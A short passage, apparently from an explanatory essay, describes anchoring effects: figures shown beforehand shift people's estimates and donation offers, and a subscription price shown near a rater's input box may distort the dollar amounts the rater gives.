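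The biggest background effect may come from a number that raters see before they give an amount. Klein and colleagues also asked people to estimate quantities such as the population of Chicago after showing them a figure that was far too high or too low. The figure shifted estimates towards it by between 1.2 and 2.4 standard deviations, many times the effect of a changed author. The San Francisco museum visitors' offers to save seabirds also moved towards the first sum they saw, although people are probably surer of their values than of Chicago's population. A subscription price of $20 a month beside the box where a rater types a dollar amount could therefore distort that amount far more than any picture of money, whether the rater is judging the oven temperature or the letter.
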